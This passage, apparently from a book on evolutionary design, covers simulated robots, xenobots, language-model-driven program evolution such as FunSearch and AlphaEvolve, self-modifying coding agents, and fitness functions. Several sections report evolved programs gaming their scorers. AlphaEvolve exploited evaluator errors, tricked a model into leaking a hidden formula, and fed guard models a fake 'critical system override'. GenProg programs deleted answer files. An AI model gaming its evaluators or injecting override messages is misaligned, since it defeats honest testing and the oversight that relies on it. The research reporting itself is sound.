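where t is its true performance and e is the simulator's error. Selection acts only on s, so it favours overrated designs as well as good ones, as it did with the lucky neutrino antennas. Say that the true speeds of a large set of random designs average 10 cm per second, with a standard deviation of 2. Let the errors average zero, also with a standard deviation of 2, and let both follow a normal distribution and be unrelated to each other. Then, on average, half of the winner's lead over an ordinary design is real and half is error:

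| Number of candidates | Winner's score (cm/s) | Winner's true speed | Simulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 19.2 | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.8 | 16.9 | 6.9 |

This simulator is right on average, but it overestimates the winner's speed whenever there are many candidates. Searching through more candidates produces a faster robot but also widens the gap between its simulated and true speeds. With 1,000 candidates, halving the standard deviation of the errors to 1 cm per second would reduce the overestimate to about 1.4 cm per second and raise the winner's true speed to 15.8 cm per second.

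Evolution can make this problem worse than picking from a random set would, because offspring inherit tricks that exploit faults in the simulator, and later mutations can improve those tricks. Sims warned that evolving creatures will inevitably find any bug that gives them free energy, and will even exploit rounding errors.

Experimenters can avoid simulation by scoring every candidate on a real robot, as Thompson scored his circuits on a real chip, but this is slow. In one experiment, evolving a controller for even a simple task, driving a small wheeled robot around without hitting anything, took 65 hours, at 39 minutes per generation. Batteries also run down, robots break, and a person or machine has to return them to the start after each trial. Most remedies therefore keep the simulator and are designed to stop selection from exploiting its faults.

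### How much noise to add

In 1995 Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested whether random noise in the simulation would help. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects. They measured how its sensors and motors behaved and fitted the simulation's equations to the measurements. Then they evolved neural networks to control the simulated robot with no noise, with the measured amount of noise, and with twice that amount.

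They did five runs at each noise level for avoiding obstacles and another five for approaching a lamp. Afterwards they marked each controller out of ten for how well it behaved in simulation and how closely the real robot matched that behaviour. The averages were:

| Noise in simulation | Obstacles: behaviour | Obstacles: match | Lamp: behaviour | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
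| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Doubled | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise scored best in every column. The experimenters gave the scores based on their own opinions, and each average covers only five runs, so the exact figures don't mean much. The individual failures are better evidence because Jakobi and his colleagues could explain them.

One controller that evolved without noise drove round the room by turning exactly 90° at each corner. It sensed nothing on one side, which didn't matter in simulation. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90°, so it drifted off course and hit things. A controller evolved with doubled noise approached the lamp well in simulation but poorly in reality. When it faced the lamp directly, neither of its two light sensors gave a strong enough signal to drive it forward. In simulation, the extra noise occasionally raised both signals at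 once, enough to move it forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and made little progress.

### A simulation with no T-junction in it

The second failure shows that evolved controllers can exploit constant extra noise. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, therefore proposed varying the simulation from one trial to the next. The experimenter models a small set of interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are sufficient for the behaviour. Everything else in the simulation is arbitrary, and the experimenter varies it so much between trials that no controller can score reliably by using it. The modelled interactions also vary, but only by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong.

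Jakobi tested this with a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot drove up a corridor past a light on one side, and at the junction it had to turn towards the side where the light had been. It had to remember which side the light was on and avoid the walls.

His simulation, about 300 lines of code with two small tables of numbers, modelled only an endless straight corridor. To imitate a T-junction, the program waited until the simulated robot had gone far enough, then lifted it out, rotated it by 90° and put it down in the middle of a second corridor. The robot then faced a wall with open space to the left and right, as it would at a real junction, but there was also a wall behind it where a real maze has an opening. Whenever the infrared sensors pointed at that part of the wall, the program gave them high readings in some trials, low ones in others, and random ones in others. It also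 varied the width and length of the corridors, the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit section, and it slightly changed the responses of the wheels and sensors.

Each controller had ten trials and earned points for distance travelled, plus 100 for a correct turn. Reliable controllers appeared within about 1,000 generations. This took four hours of computing, and Jakobi estimated that the same tests on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. He loaded one of the controllers into a real Khepera and ran it 60 times in a maze with corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. It did the task satisfactorily every time, although no corridor in the simulation had been narrower than 13 cm. He also used the method to evolve controllers for another robot, which had to tell a triangle from a square with a camera and steer towards the triangle. These controllers also worked robustly in noisy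 real conditions.

A simulation only has to be accurate about the things the behaviour depends on, as long as the controller can't come to depend on anything else. Jakobi therefore judged success by whether the real robot reliably did its task, not by how closely it matched the simulation.

The speed example shows why variation helps. Suppose the simulator's error is independent in each of ten trials, and a candidate's score is the average. The standard deviation of the error then falls from 2 to about 0.6. The winner among 1,000 candidates is now overrated by only about 0.6 cm per second, and its true speed is 16.2. But the experimenter has to vary whatever the simulator gets wrong, because an error that stays the same in all ten trials doesn't average out.

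The method has limits, most of which Jakobi acknowledged. The experimenter has to know in advance which interactions are sufficient, which is much easier for a corridor than for a complicated task. If the simulation varies too much, no reliable controller will evolve. A controller also can't exploit physics that the experimenter didn't think of, so this kind of simulation would rule out both Thompson's tone detector and Layzell's accidental radio.

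### Randomised physics and real trials

Robotics researchers now widely use a version of Jakobi's method under the name domain randomisation. As *Time to Play* (2025) describes, they randomly vary simulated quantities such as mass and friction so that the controller can cope with their real values. In 2018, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues trained a controller for a robot arm in a simulation with randomised physics, and the real arm could then push a puck to a target without further training. They used reinforcement learning rather than evolution, so the controller improved by trial and error. But any method that searches hard for high simulated scores can exploit the simulator's errors, so randomisation applies to both.

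Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux wrote a program that scored each controller on its performance in simulation and on how closely the real robot was likely to match it. They estimated the second score by trying a few controllers on the real robot, measuring the mismatch, and using those measurements to predict the mismatch for other controllers. The program then selected controllers that were good compromises between the two scores. With about ten physical trials, they obtained controllers that worked on a small wheeled robot and on a four-legged walker.

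Real trials can also correct the simulator. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that kept several competing models of its own body. It chose movements for which the models predicted different results, compared the predictions with its sensor readings, and improved the models. Once it had a good model, it used the model to work out how to walk. When the experimenters shortened one of its legs, it revised the model and found a new gait.

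The simplest use of real trials is to finish the evolution on the real robot. Jakobi and his colleagues mention an earlier group whose controllers transferred badly from simulation to a Khepera robot but became robust after a few more generations in reality. *RoboBridge* (2026) tests a modern form of this using skills, which are reusable procedures for carrying out a task. On three real tasks, with 15 trials each, skills from simulation helped a robot straight away. They helped more after ten practice episodes on the real robot, each followed by a round of revision. Only the procedures evolved, not the robot's body.

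### Xenobots

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, evolved designs in simulation and built the best of them from living tissue. Each design was a three-dimensional arrangement of blocks representing skin and heart cells from embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. The researchers used high-precision tools to shape real tissue to match the designs. The heart cells contract, which moves the organism.

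People call the results xenobots, after the frog genus *Xenopus*. Cells from frog embryos are more practical to use than mammalian cells because they can live in fresh water without food, while mammalian cells need nutrients and carefully controlled carbon dioxide. *Biological Robots*, an article by some of the researchers, argues for using a computer because people have very little intuition about how to design with living cells.

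A simulation made of blocks leaves out nearly everything that goes on inside a cell. Some of these designs still moved when built, which fits Jakobi's principle, because movement depends mainly on where the contracting tissue is. Living material also has abilities that plastic lacks. According to *Extracellular Vesicles-Based Drug Delivery Systems*, a medical review, xenobots can repair themselves. *Mind the matter* describes later xenobots that produced new ones similar to themselves when given loose stem cells. Kriegman and colleagues suggest that such machines might deliver drugs inside the body or help clean up pollution, but these uses are still proposals.

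### Bodies that need time to learn

Evolving a body and its controller together, as Sims did, is difficult even without the reality gap, because the controller is adapted to its current body and a better body may do badly at first. Suppose a robot scores 8, and a mutation gives it a body that could score 12 with the right controller but scores 5 with the inherited one. Selection will probably discard the new body before a suitable controller can evolve.

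*Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025) reports that evolving robots' bodies and controllers together keeps missing the most promising bodies. The experimenters built simulated robots from small blocks on a grid and mapped how well different bodies could perform, so that they could compare the evolved robots with the alternatives. During evolution, each mutation changed either the controller or a single block of the body, so every new body started with a controller adapted to an old one. Lipson and Pollack had been aware of the general problem. They mentioned a possible "neonatal" stage, in which selection could favour brains able to learn to control their bodies, but left it out to keep their experiment simple.

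In *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots* (2026), simulated soft robots could learn during their lives. One evolved to grab and carry an object. The experimenters also took bodies that had evolved for one task and trained new brains for them on another. Performance always dropped, so retraining the brain doesn't always make up for a body specialised for a different task.

*Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026) focuses on how to encode a robot's body as a genotype. Its robots had complicated bodies and evolved to handle many different objects. A neural network first learned to place bodies on the surface of a many-dimensional sphere, with similar bodies close together. Each body's position then served as its genotype, so a small mutation usually produced a similar body. The experimenters were surprised that this worked so well, because the network could have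 scattered the designs into separate clusters with no path between them. The resulting robots were more dexterous than those from otherwise equivalent methods.

The experimenters still consider simulation necessary, because evolving anything but the simplest robots in the real world is too expensive. They leave open whether each robot, once in the real world, could learn the physics that its simulator got wrong or left out.

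## Programs evolved with a language model proposing the changes

In the last of those robot experiments, a neural network arranged the designs so that a small mutation usually gave a similar body. When the design is a computer program, a language model (a neural network trained to predict text, including code) can write the mutation. A random change to a program's text usually stops it from running. Genetic programming avoids most of these failures by swapping whole branches between parents, but people have to write the rules for mutation and crossover by hand, and it is hard to build knowledge of the problem into those rules. A language model can read a program and its score, then write a new version that usually runs and is plausibly better. Changes can then again be chosen to fix known weaknesses, which is the advantage Turing had hoped for.

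The rest of the loop is standard. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new program, and a database keeps good and varied programs as parents for later ones.

### FunSearch

Google DeepMind introduced its first system of this kind, FunSearch, in 2023. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues tried it on the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, in a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and lines may wrap around the edges. In two dimensions, a cap set can contain at most 4 of the 9 points. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496.

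The researchers wrote a short program that builds the set by adding points one at a time, always taking the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that assigns the priorities, which at first gave every point a priority of zero. At each step the system picked two versions of this function from the database, labelled them version 0 and version 1 in order of score, and had the language model complete version 2. The database held several separate populations, or islands. From time to time the system emptied the worst half of the islands and restarted each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

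Using about a million samples from the language model, FunSearch found a record cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. In three to seven dimensions it matched the existing records. On a related problem, the researchers read one of the evolved programs, noticed a symmetry in it, and restricted the next search to symmetric designs. That search produced a better result than the first, so the researchers contributed to the final result by reading the code.

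FunSearch also evolved rules for bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. In a test with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 0.03% more. On the smallest standard benchmark, the excess fell only from 5.81% to 5.30%. Several of the evolved rules use the fullest bin only when the item fits very tightly, which avoids leaving small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill.

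### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolved one function of 10 to 20 lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described a successor that can evolve hundreds of lines across a whole file. The user marks which parts of a working program may change and supplies the scoring function. The system then repeats these steps:

1. Take a parent from the database, with a few other programs as inspiration.
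2. Write a prompt containing the programs, their scores and any background from the user, such as equations or papers.
3. Have a language model reply with passages of code to find and passages to put in their place.
4. Apply the changes and run the new program on tests of increasing difficulty, stopping early if it does badly.
5. Store the new program and its scores in the database.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The parent program had an accuracy of 86.2%, and the prompt also contained an earlier program with 79.6%. The language model's output described the network as too small, and its changes doubled the number of main blocks from three to six and switched to a training method that discourages overfitting. Enlarging the network raises the risk of overfitting, which the new training method helps to control. Random mutation would hardly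 ever make both changes together.

AlphaEvolve used two versions of Google's Gemini model, a fast one for many suggestions and a slower one for occasional better ones. It needed thousands of samples rather than the millions FunSearch had needed, so each candidate could be tested for much longer, up to about 100 hours of computing. Its database combined islands with an archive that preserved different kinds of solution.

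### One multiplication fewer

The ordinary way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that needs only 49. Every method of this type with R multiplications corresponds to a way of writing a fixed 16 by 16 by 16 table of numbers, T, as a sum of R simple pieces:

$$T_{ijk}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}u_{ri}\,v_{rj}\,w_{rk}$$

Each r stands for one multiplication. The u values set the mixture of entries taken from the first matrix, the v values set the mixture from the second, and the w values determine where the product goes in the answer. To reduce R to 48, a program has to find 2,304 numbers that exactly reproduce all 4,096 entries of T.

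AlphaEvolve evolved an ordinary gradient-based program for finding such numbers. It scored each version on the lowest R that version reached and how often it did so from different random starts. Over 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve changed the optimiser and the starting values, added noise, and penalised values far from an integer or half-integer. Selection here improved a gradient method, whereas Sigmund had compared selection and gradients as competing methods.

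The result was a method with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers. This saves only 2%, but the saving grows when the method is applied again to blocks within blocks. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns has five such levels, so it needs about 10% fewer multiplications, since (48/49)^5 is about 0.90. The record is narrow, because an earlier system had reached 47 in an arithmetic with only two numbers, and some other methods use fewer than 49 multiplications but don't work on blocks within blocks. AlphaEvolve beat the best known figure for 14 sizes of matrix, but only matched the records of 23 for 3 by 3 matrices and 93 for 5 by 5.

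### Data centres and chips

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems:

| Task | Starting point or rival | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Rule already in use | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average |
| Splitting up a matrix calculation used to train Gemini | Experts' rule | 23% faster on average, and 1% less training time |
| Attention calculation on graphics chips | Code already optimised by a compiler | 32% faster |
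| Arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | Highly optimised circuit | Removed some unnecessary bits |

The scheduling rule is short enough to check by hand. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. If a job would take half of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory, the machine scores −3. If it would take half of the processor capacity but only a tenth of the memory, the machine scores −5.8. The rule therefore avoids using up one resource while leaving the other stranded.

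AlphaEvolve scored the rules in a simulator that used records of past workloads, so the reality gap was a risk here too. Novikov and colleagues tested the winning rule on recent workloads that evolution had not used, and measurements after its introduction confirmed the simulation's results. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, reports that the rule had by then been in use for more than a year. The circuit is a weaker example, because software that engineers use later in chip design independently found the same simplification.

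All these figures come from Google. Davis, who had earlier assessed FunSearch, pointed out that nobody outside the company could yet use or study AlphaEvolve.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who were among the mathematicians who advised on AlphaEvolve's first problems, then joined a larger test. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested it on 67 problems and reported the results, including the failures, in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. Setting up a problem took a few hours on average.

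In these experiments, AlphaEvolve usually evolved programs that search for an answer. Each program received the best answer so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on it, so one slow reply from the language model could start a search through millions of candidates with little computation. One problem was to find the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. The two earlier candidates had estimated volumes of 1.74 and 1.77, and AlphaEvolve found a solid with a volume of at least 1.81.

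In one of the failures, the right answer was already known to be about 1.5675, but AlphaEvolve reached only 1.508. Another version, given hints from an earlier paper, reached about 1.533. On another problem, AlphaEvolve found that a circle does well but missed a family of ovals that do equally well.

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem. It could not beat the record for difference bases, small sets of whole numbers whose differences include every number up to some limit, until the researchers gave it code for a classical construction. On another problem, they told it only that a construction of a certain better size was possible. It immediately made much better constructions and eventually reached that size. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system, describes experts working over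 many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Finding a useful scoring rule may therefore take much longer than starting a search, which may take only a few hours.

Other methods sometimes did better than AlphaEvolve. On one inequality, where the goal was to make a ratio as large as possible, a quick run of AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Two mathematicians, Boyer and Li, then reached 0.9016 using gradients. When the researchers ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also switched to gradient methods and eventually reached 0.961. On a similar inequality, Damek Davis tried a range of optimisation methods and could not improve on AlphaEvolve's answer.

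### Programs that exploited the evaluator

In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted, AlphaEvolve exploited errors in the evaluator's calculations. The system could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated areas under it numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a wildly irregular function that made the estimate wrong and produced impossibly high scores. The researchers think that allowing only step functions with fixed steps would have prevented this.

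In another experiment, the evolved programs had to identify a hidden function. They could send questions to a cheap language model that had been given the function and instructed never to reveal it. Some programs evolved questions about whether the function was periodic, worded in ways that sometimes made the model repeat the formula in its answer. The researchers then restricted the model's answers to "yes" or "no", which stopped the leak, although it still got many answers wrong.

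They also invented a logic puzzle with three doors and three guards, one of whom always lies. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements. AlphaEvolve found questions that should have won the top prize of 110 dollars every time, but the guards misunderstood them, so the average was only 83. Simpler wording raised it to 94. The evolved programs then sent the guards false messages, and the last program averaged the full 110 by announcing a "critical system override" that required them to tell the truth.

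The jammed gear and the accidental radio came from random changes that happened to score well. In this case, the language model described the exploit before trying it, proposing to attack the simulation instead of solving the puzzle within its rules. A model that can find flaws in a program can also find them in an evaluator, so these systems probably need more careful scoring than evolution by random changes does.

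An evolved program can also fail at part of a task simply because that part wasn't scored. The researchers wanted a tiling pattern that would work on square grids of every size, but scored it only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. The resulting program was optimal for those grids but unreliable for others.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a language model together with the program that gives it instructions and tools for working on software. Since that program is also software, an agent can try to improve it. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed a self-improving program in 2003, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are very hard to find, and for years nobody had a practical version.

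*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that tests changes to its agents' code instead of requiring proof that they help. The system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it chooses some of them as parents, each parent modifies its own code, and the system tests the resulting agents. The archive lets it return to an older agent when the newest line stops improving. The rationale is that modifying an agent is a coding task, so a better coder should also be better at improving itself.

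An agent with a higher score may not always have better offspring. One agent could solve 50% of the test problems and have offspring that average 45%, while another solves 40% and has offspring that average 55%. Choosing parents by their own scores would favour the first agent, even though the second has better offspring. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which addresses this problem by judging an agent on its whole line of descendants. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem.

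The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the human-set rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems with less human control, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, which can modify their own procedure for making modifications, and credits them with gains in several domains. Both still depend on tests that people supply to determine which changes are improvements.

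### How much of the credit belongs to selection

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed. In the version without evolution, the language model received the same starting program every time, so no improvement could build on another. This version did clearly worse on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central sphere. Replacing the mixture of models with a single small one also hurt performance on matrix multiplication. Selection and model quality therefore both mattered, at least on these two problems with three runs each.

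People outside Google have since built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, which makes it unlikely that those results depended on something only Google had. It also reports beating two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems with equal budgets. All of these comparisons were between evolutionary systems, so they can't show whether evolution was necessary.

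*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared purpose-built evolutionary systems with two simpler methods. One has the language model write many programs independently and keeps the best. The other generates a batch, shows the model some of the programs that ran successfully, and generates another batch. In every setting, at least one of the two matched or beat a purpose-built system on the same budget. Having two chances gave the simple methods some advantage, but the result still weakens the case for the more elaborate systems.

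Comparisons between evolution and independent sampling depend heavily on how the budget is measured. Many studies give each method the same number of programs, but an evolutionary method uses far more text for each one. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) counted tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. They replayed 600 recorded runs, covering three evolutionary methods on five tasks, and found that for the same number of programs, evolution used about six times as many tokens as independent sampling. With the tokens evolution uses for 100 programs, independent sampling could produce about 600. If each independent program has a 1% chance of containing a breakthrough, the chance of finding at least one rises from 63% with 100 programs to 99.8% with 600.

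After they equalised the tokens and removed programs that exploited the scorer, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the same task, its advantage was 23 to 28%. Tests with a second language model gave the same split, while tests with a third showed that the size of the advantage also depends on the model. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the same group found that the ranking of evolutionary methods changes with the budget. On one task, the method that ranked worst with a single run ranked best with forty.

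Independent sampling still involves selection, because the evaluator picks the best of many programs, but it lacks inheritance, so improvements can't build on one another. The weasel program would have had almost no chance of succeeding without inheritance. On most of these tasks, though, inheritance made a difference of only a few per cent, presumably because the language model's unaided attempts were already close to the best that either method found. The results on those tasks were therefore mostly due to the model, although inheritance mattered more on one of Oved's tasks and in AlphaEvolve's own tests.

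Selection probably contributed more to FunSearch's results than the language model did. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought that their model made little use of the problem's context and mainly supplied varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea. They also found that the exact choice of model mattered little. Georgiev and colleagues found something similar on an easy problem. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

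The people who set up the search also deserve some of the credit. *Simple Baselines* found that choosing a better set of programs to search improved the results of both simple and elaborate methods. The choice of what to search also mattered for the ST5 antenna that Lohn's group worked on, because no design with four identical arms could meet the new requirements.

### Why this is weak evidence about evolving a mind

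Programs evolved this way have beaten human experts on some problems, but this is weak evidence that selection could eventually produce a mind. The mutations come from a language model that has already learned from human work through gradient-based training, whereas natural selection produced the first brains without any such source. When Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on a classical inequality whose best function is a bell curve, it proposed the bell curve at once or within two rounds. They took this as a sign that the language model had recognised the inequality and recalled the answer.

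The successes also lie close to what people already know. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is very good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. These results are evidence that selection can get more out of an existing intelligent system, as when AlphaEvolve cut the training time of the Gemini models by 1%. They are weaker evidence of what selection can do alone. Testing that would require removing the language model, which would make the mutations blind again.

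## What the fitness function has to contain

A language model can suggest a sensible next step even when the scores don't indicate one, but mutation is blind, so the fitness function alone has to guide the search. It can fail by rewarding something the experimenter didn't want, by giving no credit for the steps towards a good design, or by rewarding steps in the wrong direction. Some researchers have tried to avoid these problems by rewarding variety instead of progress, or by setting no target at all.

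### Scores that reward the wrong thing

The jammed gear and the accidental radio were both exploits. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes many others, including several from GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving its code. GenProg's fitness function counts the tests that each version passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. The tests should also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

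In another experiment, a program scored well if its output matched the correct answers, which the researchers kept in text files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave it and all the others perfect marks. In a third project, the rule limited each program's processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. The researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

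Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were edible every generation, so that no network could inherit the answer. But they always alternated food and poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored the objects, eating after poison and refusing after food. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem.

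Fixing a fitness function can also create a new exploit. Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jumped, and first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored each creature on how far the block that had started lowest got from the ground. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole. It kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air, and its score was nearly ten times that of a real jump. Karl Sims's rule for jumpers, which used the height of whichever part was lowest at the time, would probably have prevented this, because the head is near the ground when the foot is high.

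The hardest exploit to remove arose in Avida, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for computing time. Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the main environment. The programs then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so a fast mutant had a chance of looking slow during its test. He finally succeeded when he tracked copying rates along each line of descent and deleted any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

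Faults in a simulator can produce exploits even when the rule is sensible. Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier, and near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. These controllers applied a force so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a gentle landing. Reinforcement learning has similar problems. In 2016, a boat-racing program trained by OpenAI went round in circles hitting bonus targets instead of finishing the race.

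We can't tell from these stories how common exploits are, because the collection contains 32 anecdotes picked from 90 submissions to a call for surprising ones. People usually caught the exploits because they noticed a suspiciously good score, watched the design at work, and knew what sorting or jumping should look like. An experimenter who couldn't recognise a good design would find exploits much harder to catch.

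### Credit for the steps on the way

Besides ruling out exploits, a fitness function has to let selection find the intended design. Comparing the two clock programs doesn't show how much it matters to reward intermediate steps, because the programs differed in their physics as well as their scoring. In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues reported a controlled comparison in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. They used Avida, where they could change the rewards and keep everything else the same.

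Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written, 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Copying introduced random errors, and every new program replaced an old one. Programs used one unit of energy to run each instruction, and they could get more energy by performing logic functions on 32-bit strings.

The hardest function, EQU, gives a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The only logic operation among the available instructions was NAND, which gives a 0 where both strings have a 1 and a 1 everywhere else. Computing EQU takes at least five NANDs, and the shortest program Lenski's group could write for it had 19 instructions.

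A function that needed at least n NANDs multiplied a program's energy by 2^n, once per lifetime. That made the simplest function worth a factor of 2 and EQU a factor of 32. The rewards also multiplied one another, so a program that performed all eight simpler functions received 2^20, or about a million, times the basic rate. The experiment varied which of these functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
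|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million where every function earned a reward. They tried more because their programs tended to be shorter and copied themselves faster. Fifty failures make a success rate above about 6% unlikely, though they don't prove that success was impossible.

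A rough calculation suggests why. Starting from the ancestor, a program needed at least 16 mutations to perform EQU. Each instruction had a 0.0025 chance of changing when copied, and could change into any of 25 others. The chance that one copy would contain 16 particular changes was therefore

$$\left(\frac{0.0025}{25}\right)^{16}=10^{-64}$$

This exaggerates the difficulty, since many different programs can perform EQU and harmless mutations can build up over generations. But with no reward for anything simpler, selection did not preserve the useful pieces until all of them were in place.

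Lenski and colleagues traced the line of descent in one successful population. After 110 steps, a single mutation produced EQU. Removing any one of 35 of the new program's 60 instructions destroyed the function, and simpler functions also depended on 22 of those 35. The mutation just before EQU had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the new program, EQU disappeared. The route to EQU therefore went through a damaged genotype that selection would normally have eliminated, and only two programs ever had it.

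One might object that rewarding the pieces of EQU biased the experiment toward success. The researchers answered that evolutionary theory requires this, since it holds that complex features grow out of simpler ones that were already useful. That is a good answer about biology, but in engineering somebody has to provide the useful simpler tasks. The engineer doesn't need to know the route in advance. Dropping one or two of the rewards lowered the success rate only from 46% to 34%, a difference that could be chance, and no single simpler function was present in the parents of all 23 successful programs. But the experimenters knew that every function could be built from NANDs, and they set the rewards by difficulty.

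### Mazes in which progress misleads

Rewarding progress does not help if the measure of progress leads the search away from the goal, a problem researchers call deception. Lehman and Stanley studied it in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) with a simulated robot in a maze. A neural network drove the robot, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. The networks evolved using NEAT, a method that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections.

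The ordinary fitness function gave a robot that finished at a distance d from the goal a score of b − d, where b is a constant that keeps scores positive. If b is 100, a robot stuck in a dead end 10 units from the goal scores 90, while a robot halfway along the correct route but 30 units from the goal scores 70. Selection therefore favours the robot that is stuck.

Lehman and Stanley compared this rule with novelty search, which they had first described in 2008 in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards each robot for behaving differently from earlier ones. The experimenter chooses a way to describe behaviour, which in this case was the robot's final position. The novelty of a robot x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in behaviour:

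$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here μ_i is the i-th nearest neighbour, and distance in the maze was measured as the square of the distance between two robots' final positions. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7, while one that stops 10, 11 and 12 units away scores about 122. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of robots that were unusually novel when they appeared. The archive makes the population less likely to return to places it has already explored.

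Lehman and Stanley ran both methods 40 times in each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 tests per run. They also tried giving the robots random scores.

| Scoring rule | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress worked no better than scoring at random. A later passage of the paper gives four successes instead of three, which doesn't change the conclusion. Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 tests on average, while rewarding progress needed 56,000.

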